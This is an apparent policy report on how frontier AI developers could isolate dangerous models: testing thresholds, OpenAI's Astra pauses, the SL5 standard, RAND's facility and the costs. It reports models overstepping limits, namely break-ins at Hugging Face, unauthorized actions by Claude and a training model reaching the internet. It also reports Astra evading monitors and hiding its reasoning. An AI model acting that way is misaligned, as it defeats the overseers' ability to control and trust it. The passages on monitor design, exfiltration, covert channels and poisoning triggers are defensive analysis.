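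The testers could also lower the score that triggers a move. If the test then catches 95 percent of dangerous models but flags 30 percent of harmless ones, it will on average miss 0.1 dangerous models and cause 5.4 needless moves. Each additional dangerous model caught means 12 more needless moves, so the change is worthwhile only if leaving a dangerous model in the cloud is more than 12 times as bad as isolating a harmless one.

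Where the worry is theft, leaving a dangerous model in the cloud could easily be much worse than isolating a harmless one. Nobody can recover weights once a foreign state has copied them, but a developer can bring a harmless model back from isolation after a better test. Until then, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a useful tool. This favors isolating a model on suspicion and retesting it soon. The case is weaker for misuse, which a developer can limit by suspending accounts.

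OpenAI already leans toward false alarms, having treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same reasoning to Astra, then an unreleased model. But Anthropic found that ruling out danger is getting harder. If that continues, a rule of "isolate unless cleared" will eventually isolate nearly every leading model, and the capability test will add little to the compute filter.

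Retesting limits this problem but brings back some of the risk. Suppose developers in the example retested the 3.4 isolated models, with the original error rates, and returned to the cloud any that passed. About 1.6 of the 1.8 harmless models would go back, but so would 0.3 of the dangerous ones. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated, but a model that hid its abilities from one test might well hide them from the other. The second test should therefore use different methods and preferably different testers.

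Having someone other than the developer test the model would help with a conflict of interest. The developer pays for an unnecessary move to an air-gapped system, but bears only part of the harm if a model that should have been moved stays in the cloud. A company that grades its own model therefore has a reason to set a passing mark that the model will meet.

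## What have developers done when a model neared a threshold?

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case so far of a developer applying its own capability threshold. It is the first model the company has rated Critical for cyberattack, the highest level in its framework. Within a day of concluding that Astra might be that capable, OpenAI began isolating its training and testing more tightly. Less than four weeks later, it began offering Astra to customers through the cloud.

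### The first pause

OpenAI had begun to slow down before it knew how capable Astra was. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job to decide what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause interrupted some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the break-in.

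On the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced this the next day and said it was introducing isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. No law seems to have required OpenAI to tell the government, and a White House official told Axios that the company had done so voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

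By August 18, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work with Astra and for all other cyber-related research. It had designed new network controls so that a single breach would not give a model internet access. Many jobs were still waiting to move to the stricter environments, and safety research had priority. OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

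Work on Astra never stopped completely, because some training and tests already met the new requirements. But OpenAI was still writing those requirements during the weeks when it judged whether its work met them.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure only for monitoring, which it estimated takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored. A developer with a fixed number of chips would therefore get about 17 percent less inference from them with monitoring than without it (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). Automated detectors read a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

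### From Critical to the cloud

On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run under its new requirements. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the company's conclusion that Astra was indeed Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The formal rating therefore did not delay the release. The earlier delay came from the suspicion that Astra might be Critical.

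OpenAI released the model on September 3 under the name GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and repeats the Critical rating. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes the launch announcement, which promised access to a limited set of organizations that day, and to paying ChatGPT users and customers of OpenAI's API and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, over the following days. API access cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's competing Claude Fable 5. OpenAI could not have sold any of this access under a rule that moved models to isolated hardware at this level of capability.

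OpenAI did restrict who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities. It first gave them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through an access program called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refuses more requests.

Those refusals are the first of the safeguards OpenAI relied on instead of isolation. OpenAI reports that in its tests Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters then had a chance to catch the remaining 8.5 percent, but that share is not small when an attacker can try many wordings.

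OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers. Whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, automated systems check its reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorized. OpenAI warned that these systems would sometimes stop legitimate work too, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

The company had some evidence that these safeguards would work. After retesting the protections already on its public products in July, it believed they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened with the filters off. It also built decoy targets, modeled on that incident, to test whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

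But zero attempts in a set of tests is weaker evidence than it seems. On September 9, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanies the model, conceding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI relied on monitors to watch Astra, its first Critical model, but Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had seen such evasion mostly when testers asked for it, and found Astra better behaved than its predecessor overall.

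### The second pause

On September 20, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet despite controls intended to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that training run, and then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company admitted that its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

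The failure came about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under new security it considered adequate. It shows that the company could be wrong about whether its protections were good enough, and at Critical, whether work may continue depends on that judgment. The public version of Astra had different safeguards, and the failure doesn't show that those were inadequate.

Work resumed on October 1. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) describes the work as reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which suggests that customers could use Astra throughout the pause. OpenAI also ran simulated attacks on its own research systems and found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes.

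OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and says it will do so until safeguards improve enough to justify a connection. This means giving up the live web, which is useful for teaching a model to browse. The training environment is offline but not air-gapped. The September model was also supposed to be offline, but OpenAI now requires stronger limits that hold even if a model makes long and sophisticated attempts to get past them.

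In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate rules for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For customer use, it relies on protections against misuse and misalignment that work at scale. A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is much shorter than the half hour staff had in August to investigate an alert, but it excludes the time taken to decide to stop the job.

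OpenAI therefore tightened isolation where it trains and tests models, and left customers connected. A reasonable argument for this difference is that a model in training has not yet learned all the behavior OpenAI wants, and researchers sometimes run it without the filters that protect customers.

The argument covers misuse and unauthorized actions better than theft, because the weights are equally valuable to a foreign state whether researchers or customers are using the model. OpenAI does report stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the weights, but it lists them among its protections for internal development and use. Companies also have a financial reason to make the distinction, since training offline delays their research, while taking the model offline for customers would lose most of those customers. On November 5, two months after Astra's release, OpenAI launched GPT-6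 Cyber, a product built specifically for security work.

### Anthropic and the others

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, but it has since slowed its own work at least twice. After Claude models took unauthorized actions during tests, it paused some training and moved staff to other work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each of these teams had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. In October, Anthropic ended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

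The second slowdown did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic, which he leads, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require better alignment and better security for the weights first. This is unusually early to act. A developer that secures its systems before training never has to move a dangerous model off poorly protected servers.

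Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. The wait gives staff time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Neither measure requires the model to run on different hardware.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, and their median was two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Both assessments can be right, because a company can lose a good part of its lead while the field as a whole hardly slows, particularly if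 its competitors carry on and its own smaller experiments continue.

Amodei considers a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Lifland and his colleagues want a pause as soon as possible, as a first step toward an international agreement to slow down.

Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have announced comparable pauses, although models from Google and Meta also broke into other companies' systems. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who could order a pause at their own companies but were asking for a mechanism that would also cover their rivals.

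### Thresholds the company can rewrite

OpenAI's threshold led the company to act on a suspicion within a day, even though no law required it to and doing so hindered its research somewhat. A regulator would struggle to move that fast. But the companies attribute most of the year's slowdowns to other causes.

| Step in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
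| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (August) | Possible Critical cyber ability |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run (August) | The break-in and the early evidence about Astra |
| Anthropic pauses some training (summer) | Unauthorized actions by Claude |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing (September 20 to October 1) | A research model's access to the internet |
| OpenAI trains frontier models offline (by October) | Limits of current alignment, monitoring and security |
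| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | A decision to require a higher standard |

Only the restrictions on Astra followed directly from a capability threshold, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have reacted as strongly to Astra's test scores without the break-in a few weeks before. In the same week that OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra, one of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

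The bigger weakness is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, wrote the security requirements, decided that they were sufficient and sold the product. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test Astra, but its own leadership, overseen by a board committee, still decided whether to release it.

OpenAI can also change its rules while a case is open. On August 18, with Astra's status still undecided, it said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects this to models approaching the framework's limits. A revision need not weaken the rules, and OpenAI has made its research security stricter since July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing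 it. But OpenAI can also loosen its rules by the same procedure, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

OpenAI also has a more practical reason to revise its framework. Astra has passed the threshold for Critical, the framework's highest level. If later models are at least as capable, nearly all of them will be Critical too, and the rating will no longer help anyone decide which ones need more protection than Astra got. Any stricter step, such as isolated hardware, would need a higher threshold. OpenAI would have to write that threshold while already selling a Critical model, and with a good idea of which of its next models would cross it.

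## How would an air-gapped facility for a frontier model work, and what would it stop?

A developer or regulator that set a threshold above OpenAI's Critical level would need somewhere to put the models that crossed it, and two published designs show what that could look like. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes an isolated network on which a developer could train models, study them and use them in its own research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more limited facility, a sealed building that only runs a finished model. Both are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and nobody appears to have built either.

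The SL5 standard is a draft, version 0.1. Its 43 requirements add to a NIST catalog of security controls that many high-security organizations already follow. They cover only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though this does not mean they endorse all of it.

### An isolated network, with the weights in a zone of their own

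The outermost measure is an air gap around the developer's whole research network, which runs no public services. The network can still cover several sites, with chips in one state and researchers in another, as long as encrypted links join the sites and every office with a terminal meets the same building rules as the data center.

Those links are the least certain part of the air gap, because the cables must cross ground that the developer may not control. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The standard leaves open whether even this would protect the traffic from a state.

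The network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves. These hold the weights of "covered models", the ones the developer has designated as needing SL5 protection. They also hold every system that has to read those weights, whether for training, fine-tuning, inference or research into a model's internal workings. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send a model a question and receive its answer over a link whose outgoing capacity is physically limited.

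The standard also calls the enclaves air-gapped, but they don't meet the strict definition because questions and answers cross the link automatically. The true air gap is between the whole network and the outside world. A thief would have to get the weights across the narrow link and then across the air gap.

Each enclave must fit in one building, and no cable may join two enclaves directly. This seriously restricts training, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to the weights. A developer that wanted to spread one training run over several cities could move that much data only on encrypted disks. The standard says that such training may be infeasible and describes one speculative alternative, in which each site does its own reinforcement learning and couriers carry the day's updates between sites.

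Machines in an enclave run only programs that carry a cryptographic signature, which shows that the program has passed testing and that nobody has altered it since. Staff may not write or edit code interactively there, so an engineer who finds a mistake in a training program has to fix it outside, have it tested and signed again, and send it back in.

The standard sets looser rules for the rest of the isolated network because AI models are expected to do much of the research. A covered model can design an experiment, write the code and run it without full human review, as long as the experiment stays in a confined environment with few privileges. If the confinement failed, the experiment might damage other machines on the network, but it would have no connection to the internet.

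The AI chips also need defenses. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor manages the AI chips and can often read their memory, so an attacker who takes over that processor may get the weights. An SL5 chip would keep its own keys, decrypt the weights only inside itself and encrypt whatever it sends to neighboring chips. It would also support attestation, cryptographic proof of what hardware and software is running, so other systems can check the chip before sending it secrets.

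Signatures do not fully control what a chip can run. An attacker who controls the server could arrange small, approved and individually harmless operations in an order that copies secret data out, which the standard calls a composition attack. The chip could defend against this by also checking the sequence of operations, or by accepting only large blocks of operations already verified as a whole.

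### Walls, staff and deliveries

The building rules come from the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind them. Someone must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if secret material is in locked containers, or within 5 minutes if it is not.

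Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that vary with the data it is processing, and a spy with a good antenna can sometimes reconstruct the data. The building therefore needs radio shielding and its own filtered power supply. Racks that hold covered models need a second layer of shielding that cuts signal power by 100 decibels, or ten-billionfold. This is partly a precaution against the model, which might learn to vary its computations so that the chips transmit a message.

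The standard sorts staff into five levels of vetting. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a continuous escort. Two people must also approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a designated custodian. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them.

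Applicants fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and the developer interviews applicants for the upper levels and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a company can consult only the records that private employers may lawfully see, and a foreign agency that gives a recruit a false history may well have designed it to pass a check of exactly those records.

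Attackers could also get in through compromised hardware. The developer approves suppliers in advance, looks for counterfeits and examines critical parts before first use, for example with X-rays. It also tests a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work. Sampling is good at finding a fault that every chip shares, but much worse at finding a few chips that somebody has tampered with. For example, if 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 hide a modification and staff test 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 10 is under 10 percent, and the test would still have to reveal the modification.

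A developer can also reduce this risk by choosing where its parts come from. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the American think tank IAPS, recommends that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage the centers from buying components from China. That would help with some parts, but so few companies make AI chips that a developer often has no second supplier.

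An isolated developer still needs new text, code and research results from outside. All of this goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Detectors scan it for content meant to manipulate a model, such as poisoned training examples, and people review at least some of what the detectors flag. According to the standard, even the best available detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Staff record which version of a detector screened each file so that they can rescreen it when detectors improve.

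### RAND's facility for a finished model

Much of the difficulty in the SL5 standard comes from research, because researchers constantly need new code and data, and each delivery gives an attacker an opportunity. RAND's design avoids most of this difficulty by leaving research out. Its secure inference data center runs an already trained model to answer questions, using software that does not change.

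The facility has three main technical defenses. Engineers divide it into strictly separate partitions, so that an attacker who takes over one does not get the rest. Data diodes make some connections one-way. Engineers also use formal verification on the most important components, including the rules for passing data between partitions. They prove mathematically that a component meets its specification, whereas ordinary testing would only try it on some examples.

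In a simple arrangement, a question would enter through a diode that points inward, the model would produce a reply in a sealed partition, and the reply would leave through a diode that points outward. The weights could leave only through the outward diode, which sends any data it receives, so something else has to limit what reaches it. A small, verified component is well suited to this, but its proof shows only that the design meets its specification. The specification could be wrong, and the factory might not have built the chip as designed.

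Comer, who works at RAND, and Young had outlined a similar approach a few months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They listed the steps an AI data center performs, then removed every step and feature it could do without. Their design uses custom machines that run fixed software without networking, in a building with few staff and tightly restricted deliveries. Users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young compare the result to a factory, and they see "limited upside" in adding security controls to a general-purpose data center.

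There is good reason to think they are right, because remote login tools and automatic update services can help intruders as well as staff, and leaving them out removes those ways in. Formal verification is also far more practical for a small program that rarely changes than for the large, complex software of a normal data center.

But the same restrictions make the facility unsuitable for most customers. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access narrow its uses, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Upgrading to a newer model would mean bringing terabytes of unfamiliar data into a building designed to keep such data out. The design closely matches the pilot facilities that Nevo wants the US government to support.

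### How fast can answers leave before the weights can too?

A model's weights are so much larger than its answers that a link can be fast enough to send the answers but far too slow to send the weights. The SL5 standard therefore makes a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave an enclave the last line of defense, which still holds after an attacker has got past every other measure unnoticed.

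Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, or 8 trillion bits. Copying the weights out would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A link of one megabit a second could still carry about 31,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes a token. That is enough for about 1,000 people to use the model at once if each received 30 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A mass service that sent out 10 million tokens a second would need 320 megabits a second, enough for someone to send out the weights in about 7 hours.

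| Outgoing limit | Text it can carry | Time to copy the weights, using the whole link | Time to copy the weights, using 1 percent of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 310 million tokens a second | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| 320 megabits a second | 10 million tokens a second | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 31,000 tokens a second | 93 days | 25 years |

A thief who used the whole link would cut off everyone's answers, and staff would soon notice, so the last column is closer to what a careful thief would face. Traffic on a mass service can easily vary by more than 1 percent from minute to minute, so a month-long theft might look like normal variation. On the slow link, an equally careful theft would take 25 years, by which time the model would be worthless.

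A cleverly chosen limit does not avoid this. The weights in this example take up as much space as about 250 billion tokens of text, so any link that can deliver that many tokens of answers can deliver the weights in the same time. A mass service delivers that much text in 7 hours, and one with 1,000 readers takes three months. The protection comes from having few users, and the hardware caps output at what those users need.

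A thief could halve the size of the weights by storing each number less precisely, which would cut the 93 days to 46. The developer could fit more answers through the link by compressing the text or, as the standard suggests, removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If nine-tenths of the tokens were reasoning, removing them would let ten times as many answers through. The standard also suggests that a covered model could write only the plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside the enclave to carry it out.

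The method depends on the outputs being much smaller than the weights, and the standard calls for other controls where they are not. Text is small enough, but video may not be, since one high-definition stream needs around 5 megabits a second, five times the slow link's capacity. The standard leaves each developer to work out the limit from the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

Anthropic already limits the data leaving the systems that hold its model weights, though their networks remain connected. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, it called these limits "preliminary". It said that setting them had required it to learn how data was moving, which also made suspicious transfers easier to detect. It expected to lower the limits until it would be very hard to steal the weights undetected. It also described the limits as a step towards keeping the weights on air-gapped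 networks, which it said might eventually be necessary.

A newer project could make slow theft harder still. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. It is meant to confirm that nobody has tampered with the answers from Anthropic's models. At the exit of an enclave, the check might also catch a thief who disguised pieces of the weights as answers, since the model would not have produced them. The thief could still hide a little data in the choice between two genuine answers, but that would be very slow.

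### How attackers cross an air gap

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack on an isolated site. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. The worm probably arrived on USB drives that unsuspecting people plugged in. It exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about, and parts of it carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. The United States and Israel are widely believed to be responsible, though neither has officially said so.

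An SL5 facility would have been a harder target. Staff would have put the drives through the staging area, and an enclave would have rejected any program that the developer had not tested and signed, even one with another company's valid signature. But scanners are poor at catching attacks that use unknown flaws. The standard also has the AI chips accept firmware (their built-in control software) signed by the manufacturer, so a thief with the manufacturer's key could repeat part of the attack by signing malicious firmware.

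Stuxnet is stronger evidence about sabotage than about theft. The attackers wanted to break something, so they did not need to get anything out of Natanz. A saboteur could do similar damage to an AI developer by corrupting training runs or planting a hidden weakness in a model. Someone who wants the weights has to get in and then move terabytes out, and most of the SL5 design addresses that second step.

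An insider has the best chance of smuggling the model out, since the trillion-parameter model in the example would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The two-person rule forces a foreign agency to recruit two people, or one who can deceive the other. That is a real obstacle, but not an unusual one for an agency with years to work on it, which is why security depends so heavily on vetting.

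A thief could also steal encrypted disks in transit between sites. The thief would then need only the key, which is typically 256 bits long and would cross the 1-megabit link in well under a thousandth of a second. Because capping the link's rate protects large secrets but not small ones like keys, the standard puts the keys for an enclave's chips in a secure part of each chip that the rest of the server cannot read.

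Covert signals are likewise a much greater threat to keys than to weights. Shielded walls and filtered power are meant to block leaks through radio waves and power use, but a modified chip or a compromised model might leak data by a route the builders overlooked. At 100 bits a second, the weights would take about 2,500 years to leak, while a key would take under three seconds.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) addresses this problem for a different purpose, which is to help the parties to a future treaty check how a data center uses its chips. Devices that monitor the cables work for this only if almost all communication goes through those cables. An isolated facility has one advantage, which is that its owner wants to find the leaks, whereas a treaty inspector may face an owner who is hiding them.

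Poisoned data enters the way Stuxnet did, inside something the staff want. An attacker might plant examples in a public dataset that teach a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. The air gap would prevent the attacker from using the model remotely, but someone could include the phrase in a later delivery of data. The harm could also spread within the facility, since a developer may use the same model to review code or strengthen its defenses. The standard warns that a state might attack the software and the training data together.

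Isolation protects only what is inside the facility, and developers often let others work with their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a configuration mistake in another organization's test environment had left the company's models connected when they carried out their break-ins. If a model were isolated, outside testers would have to bring their tests to the facility. The same page describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers had connected it deliberately, so better containment would have helped only if it had ruled out that kind of test altogether.

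Forgotten copies are a similar problem. Nevo lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to get around a security system. A developer that moved a model into a sealed facility after months on ordinary servers would have to find and erase every backup and test copy, and could never be quite sure that nobody had already stolen one.

### Answers and ideas

The developer would let some material out of the facility that a state or criminal might want. A program that exploits a flaw in a hospital's computers might be 10 kilobytes, which the slow link would carry in less than a tenth of a second. As with other misuse, isolation would not stop an approved user who asks for such a program. The people checking outgoing material would have to understand it well enough to recognize the danger.

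Research ideas are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, examined how a developer could protect the techniques it uses to improve its models, rather than the models themselves. They consulted 20 experts through an in-person workshop and worksheets, interviewed eight experts, and identified 44 ways to obtain such ideas. The experts thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee's tendency to say too much at a conference. Some ideas can be passed on in a few lines of code or a short conversation.

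A company that wanted to protect its ideas as strictly as SL5 protects weights would have to isolate its researchers as well as its machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an arrangement that bans remote work, restricts travel and possibly houses researchers on site. Nobody could work on more than one of the most secret projects. This would especially hinder AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different projects.

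The experts disagreed about some of the measures that the SL5 standard requires. Some of those from ordinary computer security doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against a state. The intelligence experts have probably seen more attacks of this kind, but few of those attacks can be described in public, so their view is hard to check.

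A stolen idea is worth less than stolen weights in one respect, because the thief still has to train a model, which takes chips, money and time. A state with plenty of all three might recruit a researcher instead of stealing the weights. Against such a state, guarding only the weights may delay a rival model without preventing it.

### What does not exist yet

The SL5 Task Force aims for AI companies to be able to reach this level of security in 2028 or 2029. The quick switch it envisions works only if the buildings, chips and staff are already in place.

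Suitable chips are not yet available. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and check their code, while an SL5 chip must do both itself. Manufacturers of commercial chips also generally do not promise protection against physical attacks. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin systems encrypt data across a whole rack. That helps with one requirement, but encryption between chips does not determine which processor controls their memory. Engineers have to design such features in before a chip goes into production, so a developer that wants them in 2029 needs to be negotiating with manufacturers now.

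Companies also lack a government's legal powers to vet staff. According to the standard, they might get help through classified contracts or an information-sharing agreement, or new laws might be necessary. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its employees. It is also unsettled who would certify a facility. The draft gives this job to the company's own security chief, but leaves open whether such a certificate would mean much compared with a government's.

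Existing standards do not fill the gap. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that data centers for training frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. That value attracts capable states and sophisticated insiders, and common data center standards were not written with AI training in mind.

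RAND is more optimistic about its own design, which it thinks developers could build today with proven technology. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a facility that runs one finished model on fixed software does not have to support thousands of researchers or a constant supply of new code. Still, RAND's next step is detailed design and a prototype, so the design has not yet been tested in a real facility.

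In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that after its first discussions, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But by October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, mostly to find out how much the security would slow its staff. It now plans to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future" and has begun to introduce other controls from the project into its working systems.

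The SL5 Task Force expects automated AI research to arrive before SL5 does, and that expectation looks well founded. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate such research, or greatly speed it up, as soon as early 2027. Even if the work went to plan, the full facility would arrive a year or more later. A developer whose model reached that level before the facility was ready would have to hold the model back, use a smaller facility like RAND's and give up most research on it, or keep using connected servers.

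## What would isolation cost, and could a guarded cloud service do instead?

If a developer keeps a dangerous model on connected servers, it can still serve customers and add protections short of an air gap. Whether those protections are an acceptable substitute depends partly on the cost of isolation, which is far higher for a product than for a model that only the developer's own researchers use.

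### What stops working behind an air gap

An isolated model can't search the web, so it can draw only on its training data and the files staff bring in. An agent built on it can still write and test code inside the facility, but it can't answer a customer's email or repair a company's website. Updates also take longer, because someone has to test each correction and carry it in, whereas the operator of a cloud service can correct a faulty filter for every user within minutes. Staff can't work from home. Most customers would leave, since few would send an employee to a guarded building for routine work such as summarizing a contract.

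Isolation therefore destroys most of a product's value. A model for internal research keeps much more of its value, because training, experiments and analysis can all take place inside the facility.

Research would still suffer. *Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, describes how strict security would affect researchers. They would wait for approval before running experiments or using new tools. They could not take large results out of the network, in case the data revealed something about the weights, and they would hear less about other teams' work. The author thinks safety research might suffer most, because much of it involves experimenting on the newest model, and letting many people do that raises the risk of theft. The author still considers this a small sacrifice for securing a technology that might cause extreme harm.

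Short waits for approval add up. If a researcher can run and analyze one experiment a day and each approval adds half a day, then in 20 working days the researcher finishes 13 experiments instead of 20, even on isolated computers that are just as fast. Someone with several experiments waiting at once would lose less, but the delay is hard to avoid when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

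### Few figures for the cost

No AI company seems to have published a measurement of how much an air gap slows its research, although Anthropic built its secure prototypes mostly to find out. Price information is also scarce. Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars is an estimate for full-scale facilities that do not yet exist. The Pentagon announced in May 2026 that eight companies would supply AI for its classified networks but did not say what it was paying them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

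One US official estimated the lost productivity, saying that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplishes what takes four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This twelvefold difference doesn't measure the effect of an air gap, because the official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The official complained of being unable to connect other programs to it, build agents or use it inside an email inbox, all of which an air-gapped network could allow for work done within the network. The Pentagon's account of GenAI.mil is also more favorable, reporting that users deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there in five months (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

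The evidence about delay is better. Microsoft spent 18 months developing an isolated version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, including overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa (McKay, *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*). New models can be slow to reach even unclassified government systems. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A few days later, OpenAI began offering Astra to its cloud customers.

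A developer can reduce the cost by preparing early. IAPS argues that building security features into a data center is simpler and cheaper than adding them later. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, written for companies' security chiefs, suggests inexpensive steps such as laying extra network cables before they are needed. A company could also learn what an air gap would break by recording, with its employees' consent, which websites they use.

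### Frontier models on government networks

Government systems show that a leading model can be useful without the internet. In May 2024, Microsoft put a GPT-4 system into service on an air-gapped, top-secret cloud. It was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet, according to a Microsoft executive cited in Fortune (2024).

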